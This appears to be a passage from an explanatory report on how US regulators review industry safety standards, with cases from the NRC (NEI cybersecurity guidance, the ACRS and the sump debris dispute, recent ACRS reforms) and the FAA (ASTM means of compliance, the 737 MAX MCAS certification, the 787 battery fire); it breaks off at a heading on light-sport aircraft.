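The NRC usually attaches conditions to a flawed standard, but it sometimes withholds approval altogether. In 2017 it withheld approval from revision 5 of NEI 13-10, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017). Nuclear plant owners use this guidance to decide how much protection from cyberattacks each important digital device needs. NEI had asked the NRC on 10 February 2017 to endorse the revision.

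The NRC declined on 21 July in a letter, *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 5* (2017). It objected mainly because NEI had replaced "safety" with "safety-related", which has a narrower meaning in nuclear regulation. The NRC explained that the new wording would leave out some equipment that a plant relies on during events outside the accident analyses in its safety report. Such equipment would no longer count as a "direct" critical digital asset, the category that gets the fullest protection, even though an attack on it could seriously affect safety functions.

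In a hypothetical example, operators rely on a digitally controlled pump to cool the reactor during an unusual loss of power that the safety report does not analyse. The pump's controller would be a direct asset under the old wording, but the new wording would allow the plant to give it less protection, even though the pump and the operators' need for it had not changed.

NRC staff told NEI to restore the old term and add a definition of safety functions that covered both kinds of equipment. They enclosed a copy marked up with the changes they wanted. According to the NRC (2017) record of the decision, NEI issued revision 6 on 31 August and the NRC endorsed it on 7 September, 48 days after the refusal.

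The refusal was short, but it probably stopped a weaker rule from spreading across the industry. Revision 5 acknowledged "input and guidance" from the NRC, but the agency's earlier involvement hadn't prevented the problem or stopped reviewers from objecting. The marked-up copy also blurred drafting and review, because the reviewers supplied some of the text they wanted to approve. An outside body sometimes also reviews NEI guidance and advises the NRC by letter.

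The NRC can also respond to a proposal without endorsing or refusing it. In a later white paper, NEI proposed changes to its cybersecurity guidance for equipment in the "balance of plant", broadly the part outside the reactor systems. The NRC replied that its letter was not an endorsement. Owners who made the changes were responsible for ensuring that their security plans were not weakened, and had to keep their assessments available for inspectors. Owners were therefore free to act, but with less assurance than an endorsement would have given. NEI submitted revision 7 of NEI 13-10 in October 2021, after the NRC had accepted a series of white papers.

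### Small aircraft and ASTM committee F44

The FAA has given industry standards a larger role in its rules for small aircraft. Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations sets safety requirements for the design of normal category airplanes, which carry up to 19 passengers. It used to contain many detailed technical requirements. For example, a stall warning had to begin at least five knots above stalling speed. After Congress passed a law in 2013 telling the FAA to modernise these rules, the agency rewrote them to state the outcomes a design must achieve. The new version, which took effect in August 2017, requires a clear and distinctive warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall, but does not specify the margin in knots.

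A manufacturer still needs a way to show that its warning meets the rule. The FAA calls this a means of compliance. It looked mainly to ASTM International, a private standards body, for these methods. ASTM's committee F44 writes consensus standards for general aviation aircraft, and the FAA reviews them and publishes a notice of those it accepts. A manufacturer can follow an accepted standard or ask the FAA to accept another means of compliance.

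The FAA announced the first batch in May 2018, in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards*. It accepted 63 means of compliance based on 30 ASTM standards. Of the 63, 46 used the ASTM standards as published and 17 (27%) combined them with FAA changes. This suggests that the agency was willing to amend the committee's work, but the figures don't show how many of the 30 standards it changed or how important the changes were.

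The public had less say when the FAA accepted the 63 methods than it does when the NRC adopts the ASME Code. The NRC proposes its conditions and considers comments before they take effect. The FAA accepted the methods and asked for comments in the same notice, with a deadline of 10 July, according to General Aviation News' *FAA publishes means to comply with Part 23, seeks public comment* (2018). The FAA's procedure is quicker, and the agency can accept a new method without rewriting the regulation.

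The FAA still approves specific editions of a standard. Its *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020) reviewed 35 ASTM standards as the basis for complying with 65 sections of Part 23. In May 2025, *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepted ASTM F3264-24, the 2024 edition of that standard. The agency's latest table of accepted methods took effect on 18 November 2026.

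Outcome-based rules allow designs that the FAA did not foresee, but they also make the review of each standard more important. A committee could not propose a margin of three knots when the regulation required five, but it can if the regulation requires only a sufficient margin. The FAA's reviewers then have to know enough about stalls to decide whether three knots is sufficient. The FAA also relies on ASTM standards for light-sport aircraft, but there the manufacturer itself declares that the aircraft complies.

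## Independent advisory review: the reactor safeguards committee

NRC staff who review an industry standard can make mistakes. They work to deadlines, some of them may have helped draft the document, and they often rely on the same research as the industry. Advisory review adds a second group of experts, from outside both the industry and the agency's staff, who examine the staff's conclusions. They tell the approver whether they think the approval is sound, and publish their reasons. They don't write the standard, approve it or check any product against it.

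For nuclear reactors in the United States, this is the job of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

### How the committee works

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, set up its first group of outside safety advisers in 1947. The group had no basis in law until 1957. In 1956, it told the AEC that it lacked evidence that a proposed reactor near Detroit, Fermi 1, could operate there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advice from the public. Congress responded by writing the committee into the Atomic Energy Act. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 1957 law required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and the AEC to make the committee's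 reports public.

The law allows up to 15 members, whom the NRC's commissioners appoint to four-year terms. They serve part-time and come mostly from universities, national laboratories and the nuclear industry. Some have also worked for the NRC. One member whose background the NRC described in early 2026 had spent seven years there and written some of its guidance on earthquakes. Members count as special government employees, so federal law bars them from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The NRC can also require a candidate to sell shares or give up contracts before joining. These rules deal with current interests but can't do much about habits of thought from a career in the industry.

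The committee normally meets about ten times a year, and its subcommittees hold about 50 more meetings. Federal law on advisory committees makes most of these meetings public, although members can close a session for reasons such as protecting commercial secrets. Members may speak freely in meetings, but the committee gives its official view only in letters.

ACRS (2024), a guide for members, describes how the committee writes a report, a process it calls "time consuming and arduous". A lead member drafts the report and reads it aloud at a meeting of the full committee. The members then put the text on a screen and edit it line by line, sometimes taking informal votes on the wording. A member who disagrees on a major point can attach separate comments. To protect the committee's independence, the guide allows NRC staff and the company concerned to correct only factual errors.

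The NRC formally responds to each letter unless the committee says no response is needed. But the committee has no veto, so the agency can proceed against its advice.

### Debris in the sump

One of the committee's sharpest disagreements with NRC staff was over NEI 04-07, a guidance document from NEI, the industry's trade association. It dealt with what happens after a large pipe breaks in a pressurised water reactor.

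Water and steam would burst from the pipe with enough force to strip insulation and paint from nearby equipment. Emergency pumps would cool the core with water from a storage tank until the tank ran low. They would then reuse water that had collected in the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building. Screens over the sump keep debris out of the pumps. If enough debris built up on the screens, too little water would get through and the pumps might stop working properly, leaving the core without cooling.

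The NRC had known about this problem since 1979 and thought it had resolved it in 1985. However, later research on boiling water reactors, the other main type of US reactor, revealed ways for screens to clog that the agency had not considered. According to the NRC's *Issue 191*, a history of the problem, calculations in 2001 for 69 representative cases showed that clogging was a credible concern for pressurised water reactors too, and the ACRS agreed.

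NEI submitted its method on 28 May 2004. In outline, a plant owner would work through these steps:

1. Assume that a particular pipe breaks, and mark out a "zone of influence" around it in which the jet would destroy insulation and paint.
2. Estimate how much debris this would create and how much of it the water would carry to the screens.
3. Calculate the "head loss", which is the pressure the water would lose in passing through the layer of debris.
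4. Check whether the pumps would still have enough pressure at their inlets.

NEI set out a simple baseline version of this calculation and refinements that owners could use to make it more realistic. It also offered an alternative that accounted for how likely breaks of different sizes were.

The committee began examining the method before the NRC staff had finished their evaluation. In June, at ACRS's *Thermal Hydraulics Subcommittee Meeting* (2004), NEI and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse presented the industry's approach to members. By September, the staff had drafted an evaluation that accepted the method with several changes. They believed the modified method was conservative, meaning any errors would tend to overstate the danger.

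On 18 October, the committee advised the NRC not to issue the evaluation in its existing form. In ACRS's *Safety Evaluation of the Industry Guidelines* (2004), members wrote that they were "surprised to find significant technical errors of a fundamental nature" in the research behind the guidance. One error was that the jet model used the density of stationary fluid at a point where the fluid would be moving faster than sound. The model also relied on approximations that could produce answers differing by a factor of four. An owner who used it could therefore badly misjudge how much insulation a jet would destroy.

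The jet model came from a consensus standard that the American Nuclear Society had published in 1988. The head loss formula, in which the committee also found basic errors, came from a 1995 report in the NRC's research series. A few outside specialists found the errors by checking the equations, after a consensus process, an industry task force and a staff review had all failed to remove them.

One member, Graham Wallis, did much of that work, writing three of the five technical critiques that the committee cited. So the committee's value in this case depended a good deal on having the right person on it.

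The committee also thought that the guidance on "thin beds" was confusing. These are layers of fine debris that block water far more than their thickness would suggest. In one test at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the head loss rose tenfold in two hours while the flow stayed the same, and nobody had a proven explanation. The debris in that test included calcium silicate, a common insulation material, in an amount enough to form a layer 0.018 inches thick. On a screen of 100 square feet, that would take only about a gallon. If such a layer could form anywhere within the debris, the committee reasoned, essentially no plant could safely have any of this insulation. Yet NRC staff had agreed with NEI that it was conservative to assume that debris would spread evenly over the screens, which the committee called "a step of faith".

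The staff took a strict position on paint, and the committee still objected. NEI had proposed that approved paint would survive pressures of up to 1,000 pounds per square inch. The staff rejected this and told owners to assume that a jet would destroy all such paint within ten pipe diameters of the break. The committee objected because the staff had given no reason for choosing ten. It was also unclear whether the paint would arrive as particles or as flakes, which might cover a screen. The committee wanted a sound basis for the calculation, whether the result was a stricter rule or a more lenient one.

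### What changed after the letter

The staff replied on 26 November and approved the method ten days later, with conditions. Suzanne Black (2004), the NRC director responsible for the review, told NEI in *Pressurized Water Reactor Containment Sump Evaluation Methodology* that some parts were acceptable as written and that others needed the modifications in the staff's evaluation. The NRC (2004) announced the approval in a press release on 9 December, quoting Black as saying that plants could now "definitively determine" how their sumps would perform.

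The next day, the committee disputed the staff's replies one by one in a second letter, also titled *Safety Evaluation of the Industry Guidelines* (2004). For example, the formula for head loss implied that water could compress a bed of pure fibre to the density of packed particles, which members said "makes no sense". The staff had conceded that nobody understood very well how a jet would affect paint, but argued that conservative assumptions covered the uncertainty. The committee replied that these assumptions were "only engineering judgment, without any technical basis", since nobody knew how large the uncertainty was.

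The exchange had some immediate effects. For instance, the staff told the American Nuclear Society about the committee's criticisms of its 1988 standard. But the staff kept using the jet model, and the committee still considered the guidance on several other subjects inadequate.

Chemical effects were one of those subjects. The committee had warned in October that the guidance contained nothing definite about them and that they might prove very important. The NRC and the industry had started a joint test programme that year. By August 2005 the tests had shown that materials in the sump could react to form solids that could clog a bed of fibre. The NRC and plant owners then needed several more years of research.

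Meanwhile, owners replaced their screens. They committed to do so at all but three plants, which had modified theirs within the previous five years. At the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, the new screens had an area of 1,880 square feet, according to Billings, Kaspar and Kee in *Generic Safety Issue 191*. The arguments over calculations continued. In March 2010, the NRC staff rejected tests that some owners had used to claim that a break would create less debris. In 2012, the commissioners gave owners a choice of ways to resolve the problem, some of which relied on estimates of risk. In 2004, the committee had pressed for fuller use of such estimates.

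The NRC's original deadline for completing corrective work was the end of 2007. It closed the issue in July 2019, by which time it considered the technical questions well understood.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the committee. The committee was right to worry about chemistry and to expect that the method would not last, but the chemical tests were under way before the staff approved the guidance. The staff also had a reasonable case for going ahead. A much larger screen helps under almost any theory of how debris behaves, and waiting for a correct theory might have left the small screens in place for years. Wallis and another member, Peter Ford, made a similar point in comments attached to the October letter. They agreed with their colleagues about the errors but suggested that owners start with steps that didn't depend on the disputed models, such as removing the most troublesome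 insulation.

The committee's lack of a veto may have been useful in this case. The NRC could act on incomplete knowledge, while anyone who read the committee's letters would know not to trust the calculations too far. But owners had to show that their plants were safe using an official method that the agency's own advisers considered wrong in important respects.

### The core cooling hearing

The legal requirement behind the sump dispute is that a plant must be able to cool its core for a long time after a pipe break. It dates from an earlier argument about industry calculations, which scientists with no official role challenged at a public hearing.

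By the late 1960s, manufacturers were selling reactors so large that the containment building might not hold if the core melted. Safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water after a pipe break. Nobody had tested such a system on a full-sized reactor. The AEC relied largely on the manufacturers, who used computer models to show that it would work.

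In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The test equipment only crudely imitated a reactor, but the models had not predicted this loss of water.

In June 1971, the AEC issued interim criteria without first holding a hearing. They mainly concerned the cladding, the thin metal tubes that contain the fuel. Cladding is a zirconium alloy. When the alloy is very hot, it reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. If the cladding becomes brittle enough, it can shatter when cold water reaches it, and the fuel may then collapse into a heap that water can't cool.

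The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the evidence did not support the criteria. Together with local groups that opposed particular plants, it challenged the criteria at a national hearing that opened in January 1972 and took up about 125 days over the next year and a half. Its representatives could cross-examine witnesses from the manufacturers and the AEC, which no advisory committee can do. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose work the AEC paid for, testified that they also had doubts about the criteria. Some of the AEC's own staff turned out to share those doubts.

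The AEC issued its final rule in December 1973:

| Subject | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any point on the cladding | No numerical limit, but the cladding must not become too brittle to survive cooling | 17% of the cladding's original thickness |
| Cladding that reacts with water or steam in the whole core | 1% | 1%, measured by the hydrogen it produces |

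After long argument, the final rule lowered the temperature limit by only 100°F, and the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the rule was still far too weak. The oxidation limit was a more important change because it replaced a general statement about brittleness with a number that a reviewer could check. Temperature and oxidation have to be limited together because, above about 2,200°F, more oxygen dissolves into the metal beneath the oxidised surface, so cladding can become brittle even if it has oxidised by less than 17%.

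The AEC also told manufacturers what to assume in their calculations. If a pipe carrying water into the reactor vessel broke, they had to assume that the emergency water injected in the first phase of the accident was lost, much as the Idaho tests had suggested. They also had to increase their estimate of the heat that fuel produces after shutdown. The AEC took the industry's figures for this heat from a draft American Nuclear Society standard and added its own safety margin by requiring manufacturers to multiply them by 1.2.

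In later tests on a small working reactor in Idaho, the cladding stayed considerably cooler than these calculations predicted, and in 1988 the NRC began to let owners use more realistic models. The manufacturers had been at least partly right that their systems had a safety margin. But they couldn't demonstrate it in 1971, and only a hostile hearing established how little evidence they had.

A hearing of this kind is slow and expensive, and it depends on outsiders finding the time and money to take part. An advisory committee costs much less and can examine every important document, but its members cannot make a reluctant witness answer.

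### A favourable review

Most of the committee's reviews are less dramatic than the 2004 review, and many end in agreement. In 2019 the committee considered NEI 18-04, which sets out a method for deciding which accidents an advanced reactor must withstand. A team led by the utility Southern Company had developed the method with support from the Department of Energy.

Designers who use NEI 18-04 estimate how often each possible sequence of events would occur and how much radiation it could release. They plan for events expected more than once in 100 years of operation as a normal part of a plant's life. Events expected between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years are "design basis events", and designers must also consider rarer ones, down to about once in two million years. The more frequent the event, the smaller the dose of radiation that people at the edge of the site may receive.

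The committee supported the approach in NEI 18-04 in a letter of March 2019, and the NRC endorsed the document in June 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233. The committee's support was more informative than that of a reviewer that never objects, because it had strongly criticized in public an earlier NEI document that the NRC staff wanted to approve.

The endorsement has since reduced the committee's workload. Under the committee's 2024 guide, members may not need to review a company's report on how accidents could start if the report closely follows an established process such as Regulatory Guide 1.233.

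### Is the committee too slow?

Companies that want to build new reactors have complained for years that the committee takes too long and asks about too much. The most detailed version of this complaint comes from Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors. They interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, former NRC commissioners and former staff.

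Most interviewees wanted the committee to concentrate on safety and finish its reviews sooner. The report recommends merging subcommittee and full committee meetings that cover the same material, setting timetables and asking members to explain how a question relates to safety. It also recommends that NRC managers not let members "criticize, badger, or undermine" staff who can't answer on the spot. Companies also object to paying for the time that NRC staff spend preparing for the committee's meetings.

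NEI's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) similarly proposes that the committee review only novel technologies that matter for safety, work to firm deadlines and avoid revisiting designs the NRC has already approved. These proposals are part of a larger plan in which the NRC would decide on the first reactor of a new design within 18 months and on later copies within 12.

NEI is not neutral about the committee, because its members would save money from shorter reviews and the committee once told the NRC not to approve NEI's guidance. But the complaint doesn't come only from companies. Emche and colleagues note that the committee itself proposed in 2019 to give priority to the most important risks and work more efficiently. The interviews can't show how many months the committee adds to a review, or how many of its apparently marginal questions turned out to matter.

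The main defence of broad reviews is that nobody can be sure in advance which questions will matter. In 2020, while reviewing a small reactor designed by NuScale, the committee drew attention to an unusual problem with boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. After some accidents, water with little boron could collect in one part of the vessel and then flow into the core, where it might restart the nuclear reaction. NuScale changed its design. The committee also argues in its guide that examining a company's early technical reports can save time, because a safety concern costs more to fix if it first comes up when the company applies for a licence.

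Even people who want to narrow the committee's role seldom want to abolish it. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner who co-wrote the report, told Congress in June 2026 that the commissioners had found a second opinion valuable when they were struggling with a technical question. At the same hearing, NEI's chief executive, Maria Korsnick, called the committee "a needed body", according to the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*.

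### The 2025 order and its effects

In Executive Order 14300 on NRC reform, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the agency to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires and to focus its reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. An executive order can't repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so the committee still has to review applications for new reactors and advise on proposed safety standards. But the NRC could take away the many other duties it had given the committee over the years.

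The committee narrowed its work before the NRC changed its regulations. In a published opening statement at a mid-2026 meeting, the chair said members were giving priority to new reactors and to new or revised safety standards, and would take up other safety matters only if the commissioners asked. At their July meeting, members discussed the NRC's proposed overhaul of its reactor regulations with staff, and the committee wrote to the agency about it that month. The letter, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), also acknowledges the help of several closed subcommittee sessions, so the public cannot follow all of the discussion behind the committee's published conclusions.

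The NRC published a rule to make the narrower role permanent on 17 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes its main effects:

- The NRC will no longer have to send applications to renew a reactor's licence to the committee.
- The committee will lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days.
- It will stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years.
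- Its reviews will not cover physical security or emergency planning outside the plant.
- It must have at least seven members. The law had set a maximum of 15 but no minimum, and the committee has had nine over the past year.

The commissioners can still ask for a review of any subject. The NRC estimates that the changes will save $16.1 million in total, or about $350,000 to $390,000 a year after discounting.

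Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduced a press release in which the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "focuses that expertise where it matters most". Greg Halnon, who chairs the committee, also welcomed the rule. In its list of rule changes, the NRC gives the rule a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions".

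The NRC considers the rule uncontroversial, so it used a procedure that lets a rule take effect without a separate proposal first. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

Congress may go further. The House of Representatives passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), and the bill is now before the Senate. Representative Diana Harshbarger said in July that under the bill the committee would focus on issues that directly concern reactor design, matter for safety, are novel and have not already come before it (House Energy Subcommittee, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*).

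Some of these cuts are easy to defend. Most US reactors have already had their licences renewed at least once, so the NRC staff have plenty of practice with renewals. The narrower committee would probably still have found NuScale's boron problem, because the design was new.

The sump dispute is a harder test. It concerned ordinary reactors that had been running for decades, and a problem that the NRC thought it had solved in 1985. The committee had also considered the problem in 2001 and agreed with the staff. Under the House bill, members might still have been able to review NEI 04-07 as a proposed safety standard, or the commissioners might have asked them to. But a company or an NRC manager in a hurry could have argued that the subject was neither novel nor new to the committee. The errors Wallis found were in a standard from 1988 and a research report from 1995, which nobody would have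 singled out as novel.

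## When the manufacturer also judges compliance: aviation cases

The advisers who found errors in the sump guidance were checking a document. Someone also has to check that the product meets the standard, and in American aviation that person often works for the manufacturer. Even a good standard won't help much if the person checking is badly informed or under pressure.

### How the FAA delegates its work

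An airline cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft model until the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer proposes certification plans for showing that the aircraft meets each regulation, then carries out the analyses and tests. Someone must then decide whether the evidence is good enough, which the FAA calls making a finding of compliance. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

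Federal law allows the FAA to authorize qualified private people to judge compliance on its behalf. For large manufacturers, the FAA does this through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays the engineers in its ODA unit, but they represent the FAA when they make compliance findings.

The case for delegation is mostly practical. The people who design a flight-control system usually understand it better than anyone at the FAA, and most aviation regulators delegate some of their work. Boeing's ODA unit also had far more staff than the FAA office that oversaw it. The unit had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), while the office had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five Boeing models.

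The FAA has several safeguards. It can choose to make any finding itself, which it calls retaining the finding. It also audits the ODA unit, interviews the unit's members, and requires the company to protect them from "undue pressure". But the FAA has to know which findings matter most before it can sensibly decide which to retain.

### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with earlier models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

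Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

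MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The FAA's review of the aircraft's return to service (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

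A single sensor was acceptable because of how Boeing had rated the danger. Engineers classify a possible failure by its effects, and the classification determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Classification | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Major | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | About once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

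Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. For the hazardous case, it assumed a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre. MCAS could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 flight hours, since 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 is one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it in this calculation was not standard practice. If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

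### The four-second pilot

These classifications depended on how quickly a pilot would respond. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before reacting. Manufacturers seem to have treated these four seconds as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to recover from that without much trouble. But a pilot who took just over nine seconds to respond would face the full 2.5 degrees.

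The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond.

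A bad angle-of-attack reading can also set off several other warnings, which might distract a crew from the moving stabiliser. Boeing's analysis did not adequately account for these warnings. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would return the aircraft to balance each time.

Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and neither did several of its delegates who knew about the session.

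### What the FAA knew, and what it delegated

Boeing analysed the safety of MCAS using revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added the low-speed function in revision D, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C. Boeing thought another analysis was unnecessary because it considered high speed the critical case.

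Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but the written descriptions were scattered among several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. Some certification plans never mentioned MCAS's low-speed function. Boeing also left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training did not know enough to judge what pilots needed to learn.

In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. Such deception would be a problem for any system of review, even one in which FAA engineers made every finding themselves.

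But delegation made it harder for the FAA to notice the problem. The agency initially let Boeing's ODA unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and it handed over more as the project went on. It retained the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It thought FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would have asked for a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The review had the benefit of hindsight, but its team included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the United States.

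Boeing's delegates could not easily report concerns either. Under company procedures, they had to try to resolve questions within the ODA unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly on some technical points, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. FAA interviews with delegates had already led to a formal finding about undue pressure.

### Bad rules or bad checking?

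The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised both the rules and the way Boeing and the FAA used them:

| Subject | Fault in the rule or guidance | Fault in applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot response | The guidance gave reaction times without evidence | Boeing carried over old assumptions without testing them against the full set of warnings |
| Changes to an old design | The rule covered only the changes and the areas they affected, so it left out the unchanged angle-of-attack sensors | Boeing presented each change separately, although the rule's authors intended a review of the whole aircraft |
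| System safety | The FAA had not adopted improvements that a working group recommended in 2001 | Boeing did not update its analysis for the low-speed function |
| Human factors (how people interact with equipment) | The guidance did not explain how to apply the rule to a partly changed cockpit | Boeing did not assess MCAS against the rule |
| Development process | The team treated the industry standard as best practice | Boeing's process fell short of the standard in numerous places |

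The last row is the clearest example of a sound standard that failed at the checking stage. SAE International, a private standards body, publishes ARP4754A, which gives guidance on developing complex aircraft systems while keeping track of requirements and assumptions. Boeing chose to follow it, and the FAA agreed to Boeing's process. But Boeing recorded some assumptions on separate sheets, where engineers might not notice that a later design change had made them invalid. Boeing also applied the method only to the parts of the aircraft it had changed.

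Better compliance with ARP4754A might well have exposed the problem with MCAS, but compliance with every rule would not necessarily have done so, because the rule on changed designs let Boeing leave the sensors unchanged. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed that rule when they decided that the MAX did not need a new type certificate. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, warned in his covering letter that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety" once systems interact in ways nobody foresaw.

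The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put more of the blame on people. In a report written after an 18-month investigation, its majority staff named five major factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a "culture of concealment", conflicts of interest among delegates, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. That influence raises the question of regulatory capture. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), also quoted the report's description of FAA oversight as "grossly insufficient".

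The two accounts are largely compatible. The committee had Boeing's internal messages and was trying to establish who was responsible, while the technical team mainly studied certification documents and its job was to improve the process. Better guidance on reaction times would have helped even an honest company, but less so if the company withheld a bad simulator result.

### The 787's batteries

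Boeing's 787 had a different problem a few years earlier. It was among the first airliners to use large lithium-ion batteries, which the FAA's regulations did not adequately cover. In 2007, the agency issued special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design with unusual features. One required the batteries to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

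In March 2008, about five months later, RTCA, the body behind the DO-178C software standard, published DO-311, a standard for rechargeable lithium batteries on aircraft. The special conditions stated what the battery had to achieve and left Boeing to propose the evidence, while DO-311 specified tests and the results needed to pass them. The FAA did not certify the 787 until 2011, but it did not require Boeing to meet DO-311. Manufacturers like having the requirements fixed early because they don't have to redesign an aircraft each time a committee publishes a new standard.

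On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, traced the fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. The cell went into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce more heat. The runaway then spread to the other cells.

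Boeing's safety assessment assumed that such a short circuit would make one cell release gas but would not start a fire. Boeing gave no engineering justification for this, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014). Boeing also did not consider what would happen if the assumption was wrong. Nine days after the Boston fire, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan because of a battery failure, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then, so Boeing's estimate implied at most about a 1% chance of even one such event.

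At an NTSB hearing in April 2013, Boeing and FAA representatives said they had interpreted the special condition as covering only failures in which a cell released smoke and fire, and had believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. Investigators found no evidence of overcharging in the Boston battery. The condition was broad enough to cover what happened, but Boeing and the FAA had considered only the cause they expected.

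Delegation explains less about the Dreamliner battery fire than about MCAS. The NTSB's final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), found that the FAA's own engineers missed the flaw in the safety assessment, as did Boeing's delegates. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for not requiring a thermal runaway test, according to Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*.

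The industry's standard, DO-311, might not have prevented the fire. Its prescribed tests would have left Boeing and the FAA less room to decide which failures counted, but RTCA replaced it with a stricter version in 2017, which suggests that the 2008 tests also had gaps. A battery can also pass a laboratory test and still fail in service if the test conditions are milder than those on the aircraft.

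### Light-sport aircraft

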